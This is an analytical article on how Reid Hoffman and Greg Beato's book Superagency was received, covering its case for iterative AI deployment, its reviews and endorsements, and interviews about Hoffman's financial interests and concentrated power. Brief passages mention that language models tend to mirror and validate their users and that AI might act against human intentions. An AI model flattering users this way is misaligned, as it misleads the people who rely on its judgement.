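# Reception and Criticism of Hoffman and Beato's Superagency

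## What Superagency argues and who wrote it

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* is a book about artificial intelligence and society by Reid Hoffman, an American technology investor who co-founded LinkedIn, and Greg Beato, a journalist. Authors Equity, a New York publisher, published it on 28 January 2025, a little over two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hoffman and Beato argue that AI will give individuals more power over their own lives if very many people can use it, as earlier technologies did after similar alarms. They also argue that releasing AI in stages and correcting it will make it safer than restricting it in advance. The book has eleven chapters and 259 pages. Simon & Schuster calls it an instant New York Times and USA Today bestseller on its author page for Beato.

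Hoffman had already co-written a book about AI, *Impromptu*, with OpenAI's GPT-4 to show what such a model could do. *Superagency* starts from people's concerns about the technology. In an interview with AI News, *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), Hoffman said *Impromptu* had dealt less with those concerns.

### Agency and superagency

Hoffman and Beato use "agency" to mean a person's capacity to make choices, act on them and so influence their own life. They think most fears about AI are ultimately fears of losing it. People who worry about automation want to know whether they will still be able to support themselves and find something meaningful to do. Worries about disinformation and privacy are also about agency, since a person who is misled or watched has less control over what happens to them.

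Hoffman and Beato reason that if people fear losing agency, agency should also be the test of whether a technology is developing well. Hoffman calls this test a compass in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the book's introduction as the bookseller Porchlight republished it in February 2025. He says developers and citizens should favour the paths that increase individual and collective agency, and change course when a path turns out badly. He prefers a compass to a blueprint as an image because he thinks nobody can know the destination.

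Superagency is the social version of the same gain. Jorge Arango's review *Superagency* (November 2025) quotes the book's definition, in which superagency arises once AI has empowered "a critical mass of individuals" and the effects of their actions multiply across society. Hoffman used cars to explain the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public conversation held two days after the book's publication. A car lets its owner travel further, but the owner's family also benefits from the doctor having a car, because the doctor can come to the house when a child or grandparent is too ill to move.

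AI is supposed to work the same way, so that even people who never use it directly benefit. The web page *Synthetic Intelligence* gives examples such as a doctor who diagnoses more precisely with AI, a mechanic who identifies an obscure fault at once, and parking meters and vending machines that work in many languages.

The word "superagency" can be misread, because the industry also uses "agents" for AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Beato clarified on the podcast Keen On America that superagency concerns what happens to people when millions of them get a new tool. He added that individual agency is a starting point and compared it with individual liberty at the founding of the United States, which mattered within the larger project of building a republic.

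### The four camps

Hoffman and Beato sort opinion about AI into four groups and place themselves in the last. The definitions below follow Arango's account of the book. The descriptions of each group's attitude to regulation come from the Kirkus review, *Superagency*, and from *Doomers, Bloomers, and Zoomers* (Grindlinger, 2025), a report on the launch event in New York.

- Doomers believe that, in the worst case, superintelligent AI systems with aims of their own might destroy humanity. At its strictest, their position is that AI development should stop.
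- Gloomers believe that talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms, such as job losses, disinformation and systemic bias. They want official oversight and strict controls.
- Zoomers believe that the gains from AI will greatly exceed its risks. They want to move at full speed and often oppose regulation.
- Bloomers are optimists who accept that AI needs careful development. They do not reject regulation outright, but they expect better results from putting AI tools into the hands of many different users.

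Press accounts of the gloomers vary, partly because Hoffman's own descriptions did. At the Council on Foreign Relations he described them as people who think AI will inevitably arrive and will turn out badly, with a lot of job loss. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, likewise says they expect AI to lead inevitably to human displacement. Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future* describes them as stocking bunkers. These accounts portray resigned or frightened people, whereas the gloomers in the book have a political programme, and Hoffman and Beato set out to answer their call for oversight.

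Bloomers worry about the transition to AI. Hoffman told the Council that human beings handle new technologies very badly when they arrive, and that Europe went through nearly a century of religious war after the printing press. He still wants AI development to speed up. He expects every smartphone to have a medical assistant that is better than today's average general practitioner and costs under $5 an hour to run, and he counts the suffering before it arrives as harm caused by delay.

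### Why the authors think release makes AI safer

Much of the later argument about Superagency concerns the chapter "Innovation Is Safety," which opposes the precautionary principle. Under that principle, a government treats a new technology as dangerous by default and restricts it until someone has shown otherwise. Hoffman and Beato defend permissionless innovation, the principle that companies may launch new products without prior official approval. They recommend iterative deployment, in which a developer releases successive versions of a system to the public and corrects it based on what happens. They took the term from OpenAI, which uses it for its own practice.

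Hoffman and Beato argue that if experts cannot tell in advance which of a technology's dangers and benefits are real, rules written before its release will often address the wrong ones. Hoffman recalls that in 1961 *Time* magazine reported labour experts' belief that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed" unless business, unions and government stepped in. That mass unemployment never came, and neither did the flying cars of *The Jetsons*.

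*Superagency* also argues that a technology is hard to stop. Companies and countries compete as well as cooperate, and a ban works only if competitors keep to it too. Hoffman thinks this gets harder as a technology gets more powerful, because the reward for breaking a ban grows. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a commercial digest of the book, Hoffman and Beato conclude that heavy restriction would move development to organisations and states that care less about safety and human rights. It would also favour large corporations, which can afford compliance, over small firms and academic researchers, and so produce the concentration of power that critics of the industry say they want to prevent.

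Superagency argues that release, by contrast, produces information. Early versions of ChatGPT made up facts and responded badly to certain prompts. The book maintains that developers could find and fix such faults only through large-scale use, because a varied public tries things that laboratory testers would not think of. Developers can then start each new version knowing how the last one failed, while users get time to adjust and to judge what the system is good for. Hoffman and Beato also argue that competition helps, because a company with a poor safety record loses customers.

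Reid Hoffman again uses the car as his model. Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman (2025), in *Superagency*, the notes to an interview on their podcast Bankless, report his point that engineers arrived at seat belts and anti-lock brakes by putting cars on the road and improving them. At the launch event, Reid Hoffman said that bumpers came first, then seat belts, then airbags, and he objected to holding any large system to a standard of zero error.

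Law has a place late in this sequence. Hoffman told the Council that it was "the right thing" for the government to insist on seat belts when carmakers resisted them. He wants legislators to act on harms they can observe. Hoffman and Beato propose rules that set standards for outcomes such as safety and transparency, leave the technical means open, and change as evidence comes in. They would also create specialised oversight bodies with enough technical knowledge to keep up. Before new laws, they would rely on benchmarks, which are standardised tests, often devised by third parties, that let outsiders compare systems. They also ask readers to accept some remaining risk. Kirkus Reviews quotes their sentence that "no regulation can completely eliminate the risk of some unfortunate thing happening". Their example is the law against robbery, which makes a mugging less likely but cannot rule one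 out.

According to Shortform's summary, a developer using iterative deployment should begin with limited groups of users, decide beforehand what would count as success or failure, keep humans overseeing the process and be ready to withdraw a system that causes trouble. Hoffman makes exceptions for the gravest misuse. Asked at the Council what he would do if he were in charge of AI regulation, he put protection against rogue states, terrorists and cybercriminals first. He also urged caution about publishing model weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter a system, because someone could adapt a published model to give advice on making anthrax. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI, under which, he said, leading laboratories had security plans and tested their own systems for weaknesses.

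### Private commons

Superagency argues for mass access to AI, which most people reach through a handful of private firms that collect their data. Hoffman and Beato address this with the idea of private commons, their term for privately owned services that the public widely uses and benefits from.

SoBrief's online summary, *Superagency*, gives the fullest short account of the book's argument, though it is second-hand. It describes the users of online platforms as producers and caretakers too. They contribute information that improves the service for everyone else, much as Wikipedia volunteers do, and in return they use it free of charge. Critics often describe this exchange as extraction, as if companies were mining people for data. Hoffman and Beato instead compare it to agriculture, in which both sides cultivate something that would not otherwise exist. They add that users often receive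 more value than they create for the platform.

Arango presents the private commons as a middle way in a period when few people trust either companies or governments with their data. A related image in the book is "informational GPS". Satellite navigation came out of close cooperation between government and industry, depends on a great deal of data, and leaves drivers free to choose where they go. Hoffman and Beato think AI could similarly help people find their way through complicated questions without pushing them towards one answer.

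### The printing press, the power loom and the car

Hoffman and Beato discuss earlier inventions throughout the book because their confidence about AI rests on a pattern they see in that history. Critics predict that a new technology will dehumanise people or break up society, the technology spreads anyway, and people end up able to do more.

The introduction goes back as far as Socrates, who about 2,400 years ago objected to writing because a text cannot answer questions. In the fifteenth century, opponents of the printing press warned that it would spread heresy and misinformation and weaken the authority of clergy and scholars. Hoffman hears almost the same objections in the debate about AI. Yet modern science and medicine would be impossible without print, and books gave readers access to authors they could never have met.

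Hoffman and Beato consider what England would have lost by rejecting the power loom. They ask readers to imagine that the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century, had won. In the book's account, England soon falls behind neighbours that enjoy the advantages of industry, including workers' rights.

The car shows that a technology can take some agency away while adding more. Early critics said it damaged family life because bachelors were saving for a Model T instead of a wedding. In *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, a Fortune interview (Goldman, 2025), Hoffman concedes a different, real loss. People had less agency to ride a horse down the street, though they gained agency to travel further. He told Goldman that the change to AI will be painful too, as he thinks it always is with technologies that affect the whole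 economy, and that the task is to reduce the pain.

The introduction to Superagency raises the objection that AI is different from earlier technologies. AI can already imitate core parts of human intelligence, and many researchers expect it to act on its own before long, perhaps against human intentions. Hoffman does not see this as a reason to slow AI development. He argues that if machines may come to replace human decisions, people need to help shape them while they still can, and that they can do so only by using them. Several of the first reviewers did not accept that the book's historical comparisons apply to AI.

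### The authors

Hoffman studied symbolic systems at Stanford and philosophy at Oxford. He was on the founding board of the payments company PayPal and on its executive team when eBay bought it in 2002. He then co-founded LinkedIn, which Microsoft later bought. His interests in AI go back to 2015, and he sets out most of them in the introduction. The table also includes Manas AI, a company that uses AI to look for cancer drugs, which he launched the day before the book came out.

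| Organisation | Hoffman's role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early donor to the original nonprofit laboratory | 2015 |
| OpenAI | Leader of the first investment round in its for-profit partnership | 2019 |
| OpenAI | Board member | 2019 to early 2023 |
| Microsoft | Board member | Since 2017 |
| Greylock, a venture capital firm | Partner, with investments in other AI companies | Current at publication |
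| Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi | Co-founder, with Mustafa Suleyman | 2022 |
| Manas AI | Co-founder, with the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee | 27 January 2025 |

Inflection later concluded that a start-up in its field could not keep training very large models, and Suleyman and the staff who wanted to continue that work moved to Microsoft. Hoffman told Goldman he was disappointed that Inflection had not achieved its original aim.

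Donors to OpenAI's original nonprofit received no shares. A spokesperson told Fortune in January 2025 that Hoffman had later invested in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary through his nonprofit foundation, and that any gain on the foundation's shares would go to his philanthropic work.

Hoffman writes in the introduction that some people will think his roles give him a lasting incentive to oversell AI and play down its dangers. He answers that he invests because he believes in the technology's benefits, and watches for dangers because he wants it to succeed. Interviewers and critics pressed him on this during 2025.

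Beato is a journalist who has written about technology and culture since the early days of the web for many publications, including The New York Times, Wired and The Washington Post. Reason's *Greg Beato* page lists him as a contributing editor of the libertarian magazine. He used AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT while drafting *Superagency*, mainly as editorial aids. He acknowledged on Keen On America that his outlook is more measured than Hoffman's, and the difference showed most when the conversation turned to whether the big technology companies deserve trust.

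## The first reviews, from January 2025

Reviewers of *Superagency* disagreed most about its comparison of AI with earlier inventions such as the printing press and the car. Most who liked the book accepted the comparison. Kirkus Reviews, an American book-review magazine, published the harshest professional review and found the comparison oversimplified.

### Favourable reviews

The Wall Street Journal ran its review on the day the book came out. David Shaywitz (2025), in *Bidding Farewell To Dystopia*, opens with the same history that Hoffman and Beato use. He tells it in his own voice and treats the pattern as established before he gets to AI. He writes that living through the arrival of a transformative technology has usually been unnerving, and that doomsayers dwelt on what could go wrong with technologies that "would ultimately change the world for the better". He calls the current way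 of thinking about AI "reflexively pessimistic" and presents the book as an attempt to reset it. He illustrates this with one of Hoffman's questions: what if every child suddenly had an AI tutor as smart as Leonardo da Vinci and as empathetic as Big Bird, the *Sesame Street* character?

Arango, whose review appeared in November 2025, found the book "refreshingly pragmatic" and was persuaded by the same precedents. He concedes that people often had valid reasons to oppose new technologies, but argues that they still ended up with more agency and that regulators learned from real use which rules they needed. Travellers can now follow the route of the Donner party, the American pioneers who met disaster in the 1840s, without hardship. He also offers himself as a small example of superagency, because using AI to clarify his writing gives his readers a better post.

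Arango says that AI differs from the earlier inventions because it can sidestep human decision-making. He thinks this calls for a broad public conversation soon. He reassures readers that society can find a balance between smothering a technology and letting it upend society because "we've pulled it off before". This reassurance relies on the earlier inventions as precedents, even though he has just named a way AI differs from them.

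The warmest review came from another technology investor, Brad Feld, in *Reid Hoffman's Superagency* (September 2025). He called the book "spectacular" and a must-read for people outside technology, and he applied it to Colorado, his home state. In May 2024 the state's legislature passed what Feld describes as the first state law to broadly restrict private companies' use of AI. The governor signed it "with reservations", and within a month he, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised to revise it. Several attempts to amend it failed. In a special session in August 2025, legislators only postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

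Feld thinks Colorado acted in the wrong order. Under Hoffman's approach, he says, companies would have deployed their systems, someone would have measured whether they discriminated, and the state would then have worked on solutions. The episode supports the book's claim that legislators find it hard to write good rules in advance. It is not evidence that Hoffman's order protects people better, because the law had not taken effect when Feld wrote and he gives no figures on discrimination under either approach. Feld had also long admired Hoffman. When Hoffman co-wrote *The Alliance*, a book about managing employees, Feld ordered 100 copies for the heads of companies that his firm, Foundry Group, had invested in.

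*Reimagine Work* (April 2025), a review in TD Magazine for staff training specialists, is also favourable. The reviewer calls the book provocative and shares its optimism, but admits to being "relatively new to AI" and does not test its argument.

### The Kirkus review

The Kirkus review is unsigned and one paragraph long. The reviewer says Hoffman and Beato "promulgate industry-friendly ideas", meaning permissionless innovation, iterative development and tolerance of risk. The label is fair, since technology companies would gain from lighter rules, though the ideas may still be right.

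The reviewer also says the authors try to persuade readers that regulating industry is undemocratic and slows progress. This description is harsher than the book itself. In a passage that one reader quoted on Goodreads, the authors apply the word "undemocratic" to regulators and industry experts refining AI behind closed doors. They accept rules against harms that legislators can observe, as the previous section described.

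Kirkus's reviewer then accuses Hoffman and Beato of hyperbole, hasty generalisations and false dichotomies, without citing particular passages. One example may be Hoffman's claim in the introduction that "every new technology we've invented" has deepened and expanded what it means to be human, which is hard to defend because technologies include weapons such as poison gas. The passage about closed doors looks like a false dichotomy, because it offers a choice between secretive development by experts and continued iterative deployment, and leaves out arrangements in between, such as compulsory outside testing before a public release.

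Hoffman is more careful elsewhere in the introduction. He says constraint "alone is never enough", which leaves room for some constraint. He ends with the milder claim that technologies that seem dehumanising at first "usually" turn out to be the opposite. The charges therefore apply more to the book's rhetoric than to its considered position. Kirkus's reviewer called the book "largely sophomoric".

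### Do the historical comparisons hold?

The authors' argument from past technologies can be set out in steps:

1. The printing press, the power loom, the telephone, the car and other inventions met predictions that they would dehumanise people or break up society.
2. Those predictions were mostly wrong, and the inventions increased people's agency.
3. This happened because many people used the inventions, and engineers and legislators corrected faults as they appeared.
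4. AI resembles those inventions in the respects that produced the good result.
5. AI will therefore probably increase people's agency too, provided that developers release it widely and keep correcting it.

In the passage on Goodreads, Hoffman and Beato write that "the approach we took with automobility makes sense for AI too". They predict that people will tolerate very little risk if AI mostly produces pictures for homemade birthday cards, but will tolerate more error if it widens their choices as the car did.

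Kirkus's reviewer examines only one comparison, and it is not historical. Hoffman and Beato liken regulating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to outlawing robbery and licensing doctors and lawyers. The reviewer objects that these are "vastly different domains with distinct risks and regulatory challenges".

A defender could answer that a comparison only has to hold for the point it is used to make. *Superagency* uses this one to argue that no law reduces a risk to zero, which is as true of chatbots as of muggings, however much the two differ otherwise.

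This point supports very little. People keep laws against robbery because reducing robbery is worthwhile, and the same reasoning would favour any AI rule that reduced harm without excessive drawbacks. Licensing is an even more awkward example for Hoffman and Beato, because a doctor needs official permission before treating anyone, which is the opposite of permissionless innovation. Kirkus's example therefore illustrates a modest truth about laws that doesn't establish the policy they want. It doesn't affect their argument about the printing press and the car.

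That argument has its own weaknesses, starting with the choice of cases. Hoffman introduces his examples as inventions that were on their way to becoming "mainstays of modern living". Such a list will include few inventions that disappointed people. To find out how often alarms prove false, one would also have to count inventions that people abandoned or restricted, and those whose critics were right.

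Social media may belong in that last group. *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, a review on the Indian human resources website People Matters, calls the historical framing the book's greatest strength. But it finds no meaningful discussion of loneliness, screen addiction or the ways platforms manipulated users' psychology for profit. This gap is serious because social media is among the most recent precedents and spread much as Hoffman and Beato recommend, through early release to a mass public.

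Joachim Kehr, who edits the Journal of Space Operations & Communicator, draws attention to who benefits. He credits Hoffman with acknowledging that American output per head has almost doubled since 1980 while median household income has lagged far behind. If so, an invention can make a country much richer without helping most of its people as much. Kehr's review is weak evidence about the book, however, because he wrongly describes OpenAI as a company Hoffman launched, and his reference list includes an online summary of *Superagency* and several links with ChatGPT tags.

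The most disputed step in the book's argument is its comparison of AI to earlier inventions. A car makes a driver faster and still leaves them to choose the destination, but AI can take over part of the choosing, and the People Matters reviewer suspects that many people already hand decisions to it just to get their work done. *Superagency* itself describes a car that won't start if it detects alcohol in the driver's blood. *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* (2026), a post on a personal blog, asks whether such a car would be utopian or dystopian. People now decide for themselves whether to obey many laws, and the blogger counts that decision as part of human agency. The blogger supports the book's general argument but, like Kirkus's reviewer, thinks the analogies "flatten complex issues". Critics of the book's position on existential risk later argued that AI also differs from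 earlier inventions in that some errors with it might be impossible to undo.

Hoffman told Fortune in January 2025 that people have this discussion about every general-purpose technology, but that this does not mean there are no reasons to take it seriously. On that reading, the history of these discussions shows that widespread alarm is poor evidence of danger. This weaker argument withstands most of the reviewers' objections, but it cannot show that a particular danger is small, so it supports rapid release less than Hoffman and Beato need.

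### The authors' use of chatbots

Kirkus's reviewer also suggested that AI had affected the book's reasoning. Beato mentions "endless conversations" with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini while he and Hoffman drafted the book. The reviewer thought that parts read as if AI had written them, and that their plausible arguments might come from "a biased feedback loop" in those conversations.

Beato, who used the chatbots mainly as editorial aids, told Keen On America that writing suits this kind of collaboration because a writer can improve a text in stages. Feld says the authors "didn't use AI to write it" but used it to check facts, do research and get different perspectives.

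These accounts answer the suspicion that a machine wrote the prose, but they do not fully answer the worry about bias in the reasoning. The People Matters reviewer mentions experts' warnings that language models tend to mirror and validate what their users think. Such a model could make a weak argument seem well tested, especially when the authors asked it for other perspectives.

Still, the Kirkus reviewer offers only a conjecture and identifies no passage that such a loop produced. Hoffman gives a simpler explanation of his outlook in the introduction, where he writes that the progress and good outcomes he has taken part in as a founder and investor have "inevitably shaped" his perspective.

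### The endorsements

Endorsements count for less than reviews because publishers collect them to sell a book. The Norwegian bookseller Akademika prints ten endorsements of *Superagency* in full. At least six came from people connected to Hoffman.

| Endorser | Position | Connection with Hoffman |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Chairman and chief executive of Microsoft | Hoffman sits on Microsoft's board |
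| Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer of Microsoft | Hoffman sits on Microsoft's board |
| Greg Brockman | President and co-founder of OpenAI | Hoffman was an early donor, an investor and a board member |
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI | Hoffman chairs its advisory council and supports it financially |
| Anne-Marie Slaughter | Chief executive of New America, a think tank | Hoffman has served on its board |
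| Arianna Huffington | Founder and chief executive of Thrive Global, a wellbeing company | Friend |

Brockman and Li mention their connection in their endorsements. Nadella and Scott do not, although Microsoft sells AI products and stands to gain if the public takes the book's advice. Huffington calls herself Hoffman's friend in an article for Thrive Global that urges people to read the book. She also wants AI developers to think about helping people get better at making decisions, as well as helping them carry those decisions out.

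The other four endorsers are Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, Senator Cory Booker, CNN host Van Jones and historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari's endorsement exists in two versions. The short one, on the Simon & Schuster and Goodreads pages, reads in full "A fascinating and insightful book." In the complete version, he adds "I disagree with some of its main arguments", without specifying which, but says he hopes they are right and tells readers to judge for themselves. Publishers routinely shorten endorsements, but this cut makes his look like unqualified approval.

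### Sales and reader ratings

The bestseller status that the publisher advertises reflects early sales, which a well-known author can generate before many people have read the book.

Readers who rated *Superagency* on Goodreads were lukewarm. By August 2026 the page showed 1,215 ratings: 184 of five stars, 341 of four, 442 of three, 190 of two and 58 of one. The mean was about 3.3, the same as in March, when the page showed 1,108 ratings. People choose whether to rate a book, so these figures do not measure opinion among its readers as a whole.

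In written comments, several reviewers said they had expected a book about AI agents and found little on them. Dave Drodge, who read the book before publication for a course at Wharton, complained that Hoffman and Beato spend most of it retelling the market's past successes and trying to discredit regulation. Vinayak Hegde liked the historical examples but thought the analysis was often one-sided. Manuel Hernández lost patience on page 67, where Hoffman and Beato place people's bonds with chatbots alongside their relationships with God and with their pets.

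Nelson Zagalo, an author, wrote the most detailed hostile comment. He objects to the book's treatment of *1984*, George Orwell's novel about a state that watches its citizens through two-way telescreens. He says Hoffman suggests that Orwell missed the screens' potential for communication, since the people they pick up can also use them to be heard. Zagalo replies that this ignores the fear such a state depends on, and that people who know they are being watched begin to police themselves.

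## Questions about money and power in the 2025 interviews

Reviewers mostly judged *Superagency* as an argument about history. Interviewers in 2025 could also question Hoffman about his financial stake in the industry the book defends and his seat on Microsoft's board. They also asked who gets to decide how AI spreads and whether a few companies will end up controlling it.

### Hoffman's stake in AI

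Zoë Corbyn of the Observer asked Hoffman why anyone should listen to a man with a vested interest. He answered that a vested interest does not make a claim false, that he discloses his own interests, and that he invests according to his beliefs.

He is right that a financial interest does not make a claim false. The book's historical comparisons would be just as good or bad if a professor with no investments had written them. Readers still have reason to check an investor's claims more closely, especially those they cannot easily test.

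Hoffman does disclose his interests. When an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked about electric aircraft, he said he was an investor in Joby, which makes them, and perhaps should not talk about it at length. The presider then mentioned a recent supersonic flight, and Hoffman volunteered that he had invested in Boom, the company that made the flight. Such disclosures help listeners decide which claims to be careful about, but listeners still have to check those claims themselves.

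Hoffman gave his fullest defence in Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025), a podcast interview from April. He said he has turned down investments he thought would be bad for people, and that writing books pays him much less than other things he could do. Both claims may be true, but someone who has invested based on a belief has a financial reason not to give it up. Book income is also the wrong measure, because a book that made voters and legislators friendlier to AI could be worth far more to an investor than its royalties. Nothing shows that Hoffman wrote *Superagency* for that reason, but the low book income does not rule it out.

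Hoffman's answers also do not address which risks an author chooses to discuss. At the Council, the investor Esther Dyson told him that the real problem was predatory business models, which AI allows to grow exponentially. Hoffman joked that AI companies would be happy to hear they had business models, then returned to discussing rogue states and terrorists. His one commercial example was using AI to sell more cigarettes. The writer Jonathan Guyer asked about military AI and mentioned Microsoft's role in Israel's campaign in Gaza. Hoffman talked about the Defense Department's mission of preventing war and the need for international conventions on autonomous weapons, but did not mention Microsoft. Two unscripted answers are limited evidence, but in both he steered away from the conduct of AI companies.

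Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are well-known AI ethics critics who found a similar pattern in the book's solutions. They read all of *Superagency* for their podcast episode *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), which is an hour of open ridicule. They discuss a passage on mental health in which Hoffman and Beato start from the shortage of therapists and imagine a clinically tested AI therapist for $19.99 a month. Bender objects that Hoffman and Beato never consider paying to train more professionals or dealing with causes of distress such as poverty and bad housing. She also points out that they give no footnote for their claim that technology will contribute "30 to 80%" of any effective solution to the world's most pressing problems.

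Hanna guessed that Hoffman wrote the book to reassure investors who were losing confidence. The evidence for this is weak. Hoffman said in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman on AI 'Superagency'* that he wrote mainly for people who are sceptical or afraid of AI, and secondly for technologists. When Quartz asked him about doubts over AI's costs, he said that some start-ups would lose funding but that the leading companies would find plenty. Bender and Hanna advertised their own book, *The AI Con*, during the episode, though by Hoffman's reasoning having a book to sell does not make them wrong either.

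### Who decides

*Superagency* says that individuals may be able to avoid the pain of the transition to AI, but society cannot. Goldman suggested to Hoffman that humanity gets to decide how much pain to take on. Hoffman agreed "in a sense", but said he had never seen it happen. He said people have a right to build and offer a product, and others have a right to adopt it. He granted that cigarettes and opioids are a harder case, "but broadly, the market can choose".

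Most inventions, including the smartphone, do spread without a public vote, but this account leaves out how societies have dealt with the pain afterwards. In the book's story of a Luddite victory, workers' rights come with industry. Hanna objects that limits on child labour and protections at work came out of labour struggles in which people died. If so, the public did decide how much pain to accept, though late and through politics. Hoffman's own example of seat belts, which government imposed on reluctant carmakers, supports Hanna's point.

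Markets also reflect only the choices of people who take part in them. Bender and Hanna complain that the book treats the public as users, who get a say only after opting in to a product, and leaves out people affected by software that others use. This is a serious gap given the book's central idea, because if a family can benefit from the doctor's car without owning one, people can also be harmed by AI they never bought. For example, tenants have no subscription they can cancel if their landlord uses AI to screen applicants.

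Hoffman described a wider form of consent on Masters of Scale, a podcast he founded. He agreed with the host, Bob Safian, that technologists should not be the only people at the table. He said a technology company depends on networks of customers, investors, employees and employees' families, which together create "the consent of the governed". These groups can restrain a company, but the phrase normally covers everyone who lives under a government, including those who want nothing to do with it.

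### Jobs

Hoffman never denied in these conversations that AI would cost people their jobs. He told the Council that people who use AI may displace many others. On Masters of Scale, he said that customer service workers who follow a script are acting like robots, and that robots will do that better. He wants developers to always ask whether they could build a tool that helps workers instead of replacing them. He suggests that workers who expect to lose their jobs to someone using AI ask, "How about that human be me?" He says AI could also help them find different jobs. He admits that some people won't want to learn the new tools, but says they will have to.

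The advice to learn to use AI is useful for one person but less so for a whole workforce, because it doesn't change the number of jobs. If a firm needs six people with AI where it used to need ten, training all ten still leaves four out of work. Hoffman may be right that new kinds of work will appear, but learning to use AI does not create them.

In an interview published by Time, Hoffman was asked how workers could have a voice in how their employers use AI. He said they should start by using the tools, and that management and employees should then have honest conversations about what helps. He warned that using AI to monitor productivity would probably create bad corporate cultures. Superagency describes the AI he wants as "for you and by you, versus on you".

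He did not say what happens if management listens and then installs the monitoring anyway. Bender and Hanna ended their episode with a similar dispute. California State University had announced an AI platform for its 23 campuses, and the faculty union opposed it. The union's bargaining chair said nobody had asked the faculty's opinion. Unions can bargain over such decisions, whereas the conversations Hoffman recommends depend on the employer's goodwill.

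### Concentration of power

Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, raised the economist Daron Acemoglu's book *Power and Progress* at the Council. Acemoglu argues that innovation tends to concentrate wealth and power rather than benefit society broadly, unless political institutions protect the public interest. Rotenberg asked Hoffman how he would establish such institutions.

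Hoffman first replied that concentration was not new, since nobles and peasants existed before industry. He then said that companies building for hundreds of millions of people tend to give everyone the same product. He said Apple's Tim Cook has the same iPhone as an Uber driver, and that ChatGPT is spreading in the same way.

The iPhone example is good evidence about access but little evidence about control, because Apple decides what both phones can do. Hoffman conceded on Tech Stuff that Cook is still much wealthier and more powerful than the driver. In the same interview, he described a case in which control mattered. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. By Hoffman's account, the company then added a hidden instruction not to give that answer. Because every user had the same Grok, one instruction could change the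 answer for all of them.

Hoffman did give Rotenberg an answer about institutions. He proposed that AI companies have auditors, as they already do for their accounts, and that government be able to inspect the results even if the public could not. He said he knew of no good theory of how to build AI except through companies. Audits would help governments see what a powerful firm is doing but would not reduce its power.

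According to Shortform's summary, the book also argues that heavy regulation concentrates power. This is plausible, since a start-up and a giant may face similar legal bills. But Hoffman's own experience suggests that economics is a bigger cause. He attributed Inflection's retreat from training very large models partly to "market realities", and he told Goldman that OpenAI had moved away from its nonprofit structure because it needed more capital than philanthropy could supply. Regulation caused neither change. Legislators can also write rules that apply only above a certain size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, asked for safety testing from developers of the largest models.

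Publishing model weights would spread control more directly. Hoffman told Goldman that this benefits research institutions, but he is wary of it because the weights could be misused. Misuse is a serious concern, and his caution also means he would sometimes accept more concentrated control in exchange for more safety, a trade he warns against when regulators propose it.

Bender and Hanna attack "private commons" on similar grounds. They say people who share a commons normally govern it together, and that Hoffman and Beato leave this out of their use of the term. LinkedIn's members supply most of what makes the site useful, but Microsoft owns it and sets the rules.

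Beato shares some of the critics' caution about big technology companies. According to the broadcaster Andrew Keen's summary of their conversation on Keen On America, Beato argued that technology has historically increased individual power instead of centralising control. But he thought it would be a challenge to make sure AI benefits society broadly and not just billionaires such as Hoffman.

Beato bases his hopes partly on Pol.is and Remesh, online platforms that gather the views of large groups. Bender thought Pol.is was the one credible-sounding thing in the book, but said that its makers do not present it as AI. Pol.is uses some machine learning to group participants by how they react to one another's statements, but does not process the text. The platform may well be good for democracy, but its success would be weak evidence about chatbots.

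### Technology leaders under Trump

*Superagency* came out eight days after several technology billionaires stood on stage at Donald Trump's inauguration, an awkward moment for a book that encourages trust in AI companies. KQED's *In "SuperAgency," Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us*, a public radio programme with both authors, had the role of "tech titans in the Trump era" as one of its two subjects.

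Hoffman had supported Kamala Harris and was not invited to Trump's inauguration. In Michigan Public's *The tech bro who wasn't on Trump's inauguration stage* (2025), an NPR interview, he spoke generously of those who were invited. He said that technology was the industry he would most want in dialogue with the president's office. He also defended his friend Mark Zuckerberg, who had just ended professional fact-checking on Facebook in the United States, saying that Zuckerberg believed in free speech and should be responsive to governments. Hoffman said that he still believed in fact-checking and that social networks should take some social responsibility.

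By April, Hoffman was speaking more harshly. He told Tech Stuff that some friends had backed Trump for reasons he could respect, such as support for Israel, but that others cared only about their own power. He was hardly speaking to many in the second group.

This judgement is hard to reconcile with Hoffman's confidence in voluntary safety work. He said in the same interview that most of the AI companies involved had the "moral character" to keep testing their systems even though Trump had repealed Biden's order on his first day in office. Hoffman may have been right about most of them, but if some of the industry's leaders only want power, the public needs safeguards that don't depend on their character.

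### What Hoffman wanted from regulators

In Marketplace's *"Superagency" explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), Hoffman said that every technology ends up with some regulation. For now, he wanted narrow rules against the worst catastrophes, and dialogue and monitoring for everything else. His interviews, like the book itself, do not fit the Kirkus review's portrayal of the book as an argument against regulation.

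Hoffman told Tech Stuff that the Biden administration had done "the exact right job" with its order, and he hoped the Trump administration would bring back the same measures under Trump's name. He particularly hoped Trump would keep the safety teams and testing the order asked of the largest developers, because government officials could then ask to see the results. He was less happy with the rest of Biden's approach to technology, saying the administration had thought big technology companies were bad and wanted to hit them with a stick. When Marketplace asked whether the new politics had changed his ideas, he said only that private industry now had even more responsibility to lead.

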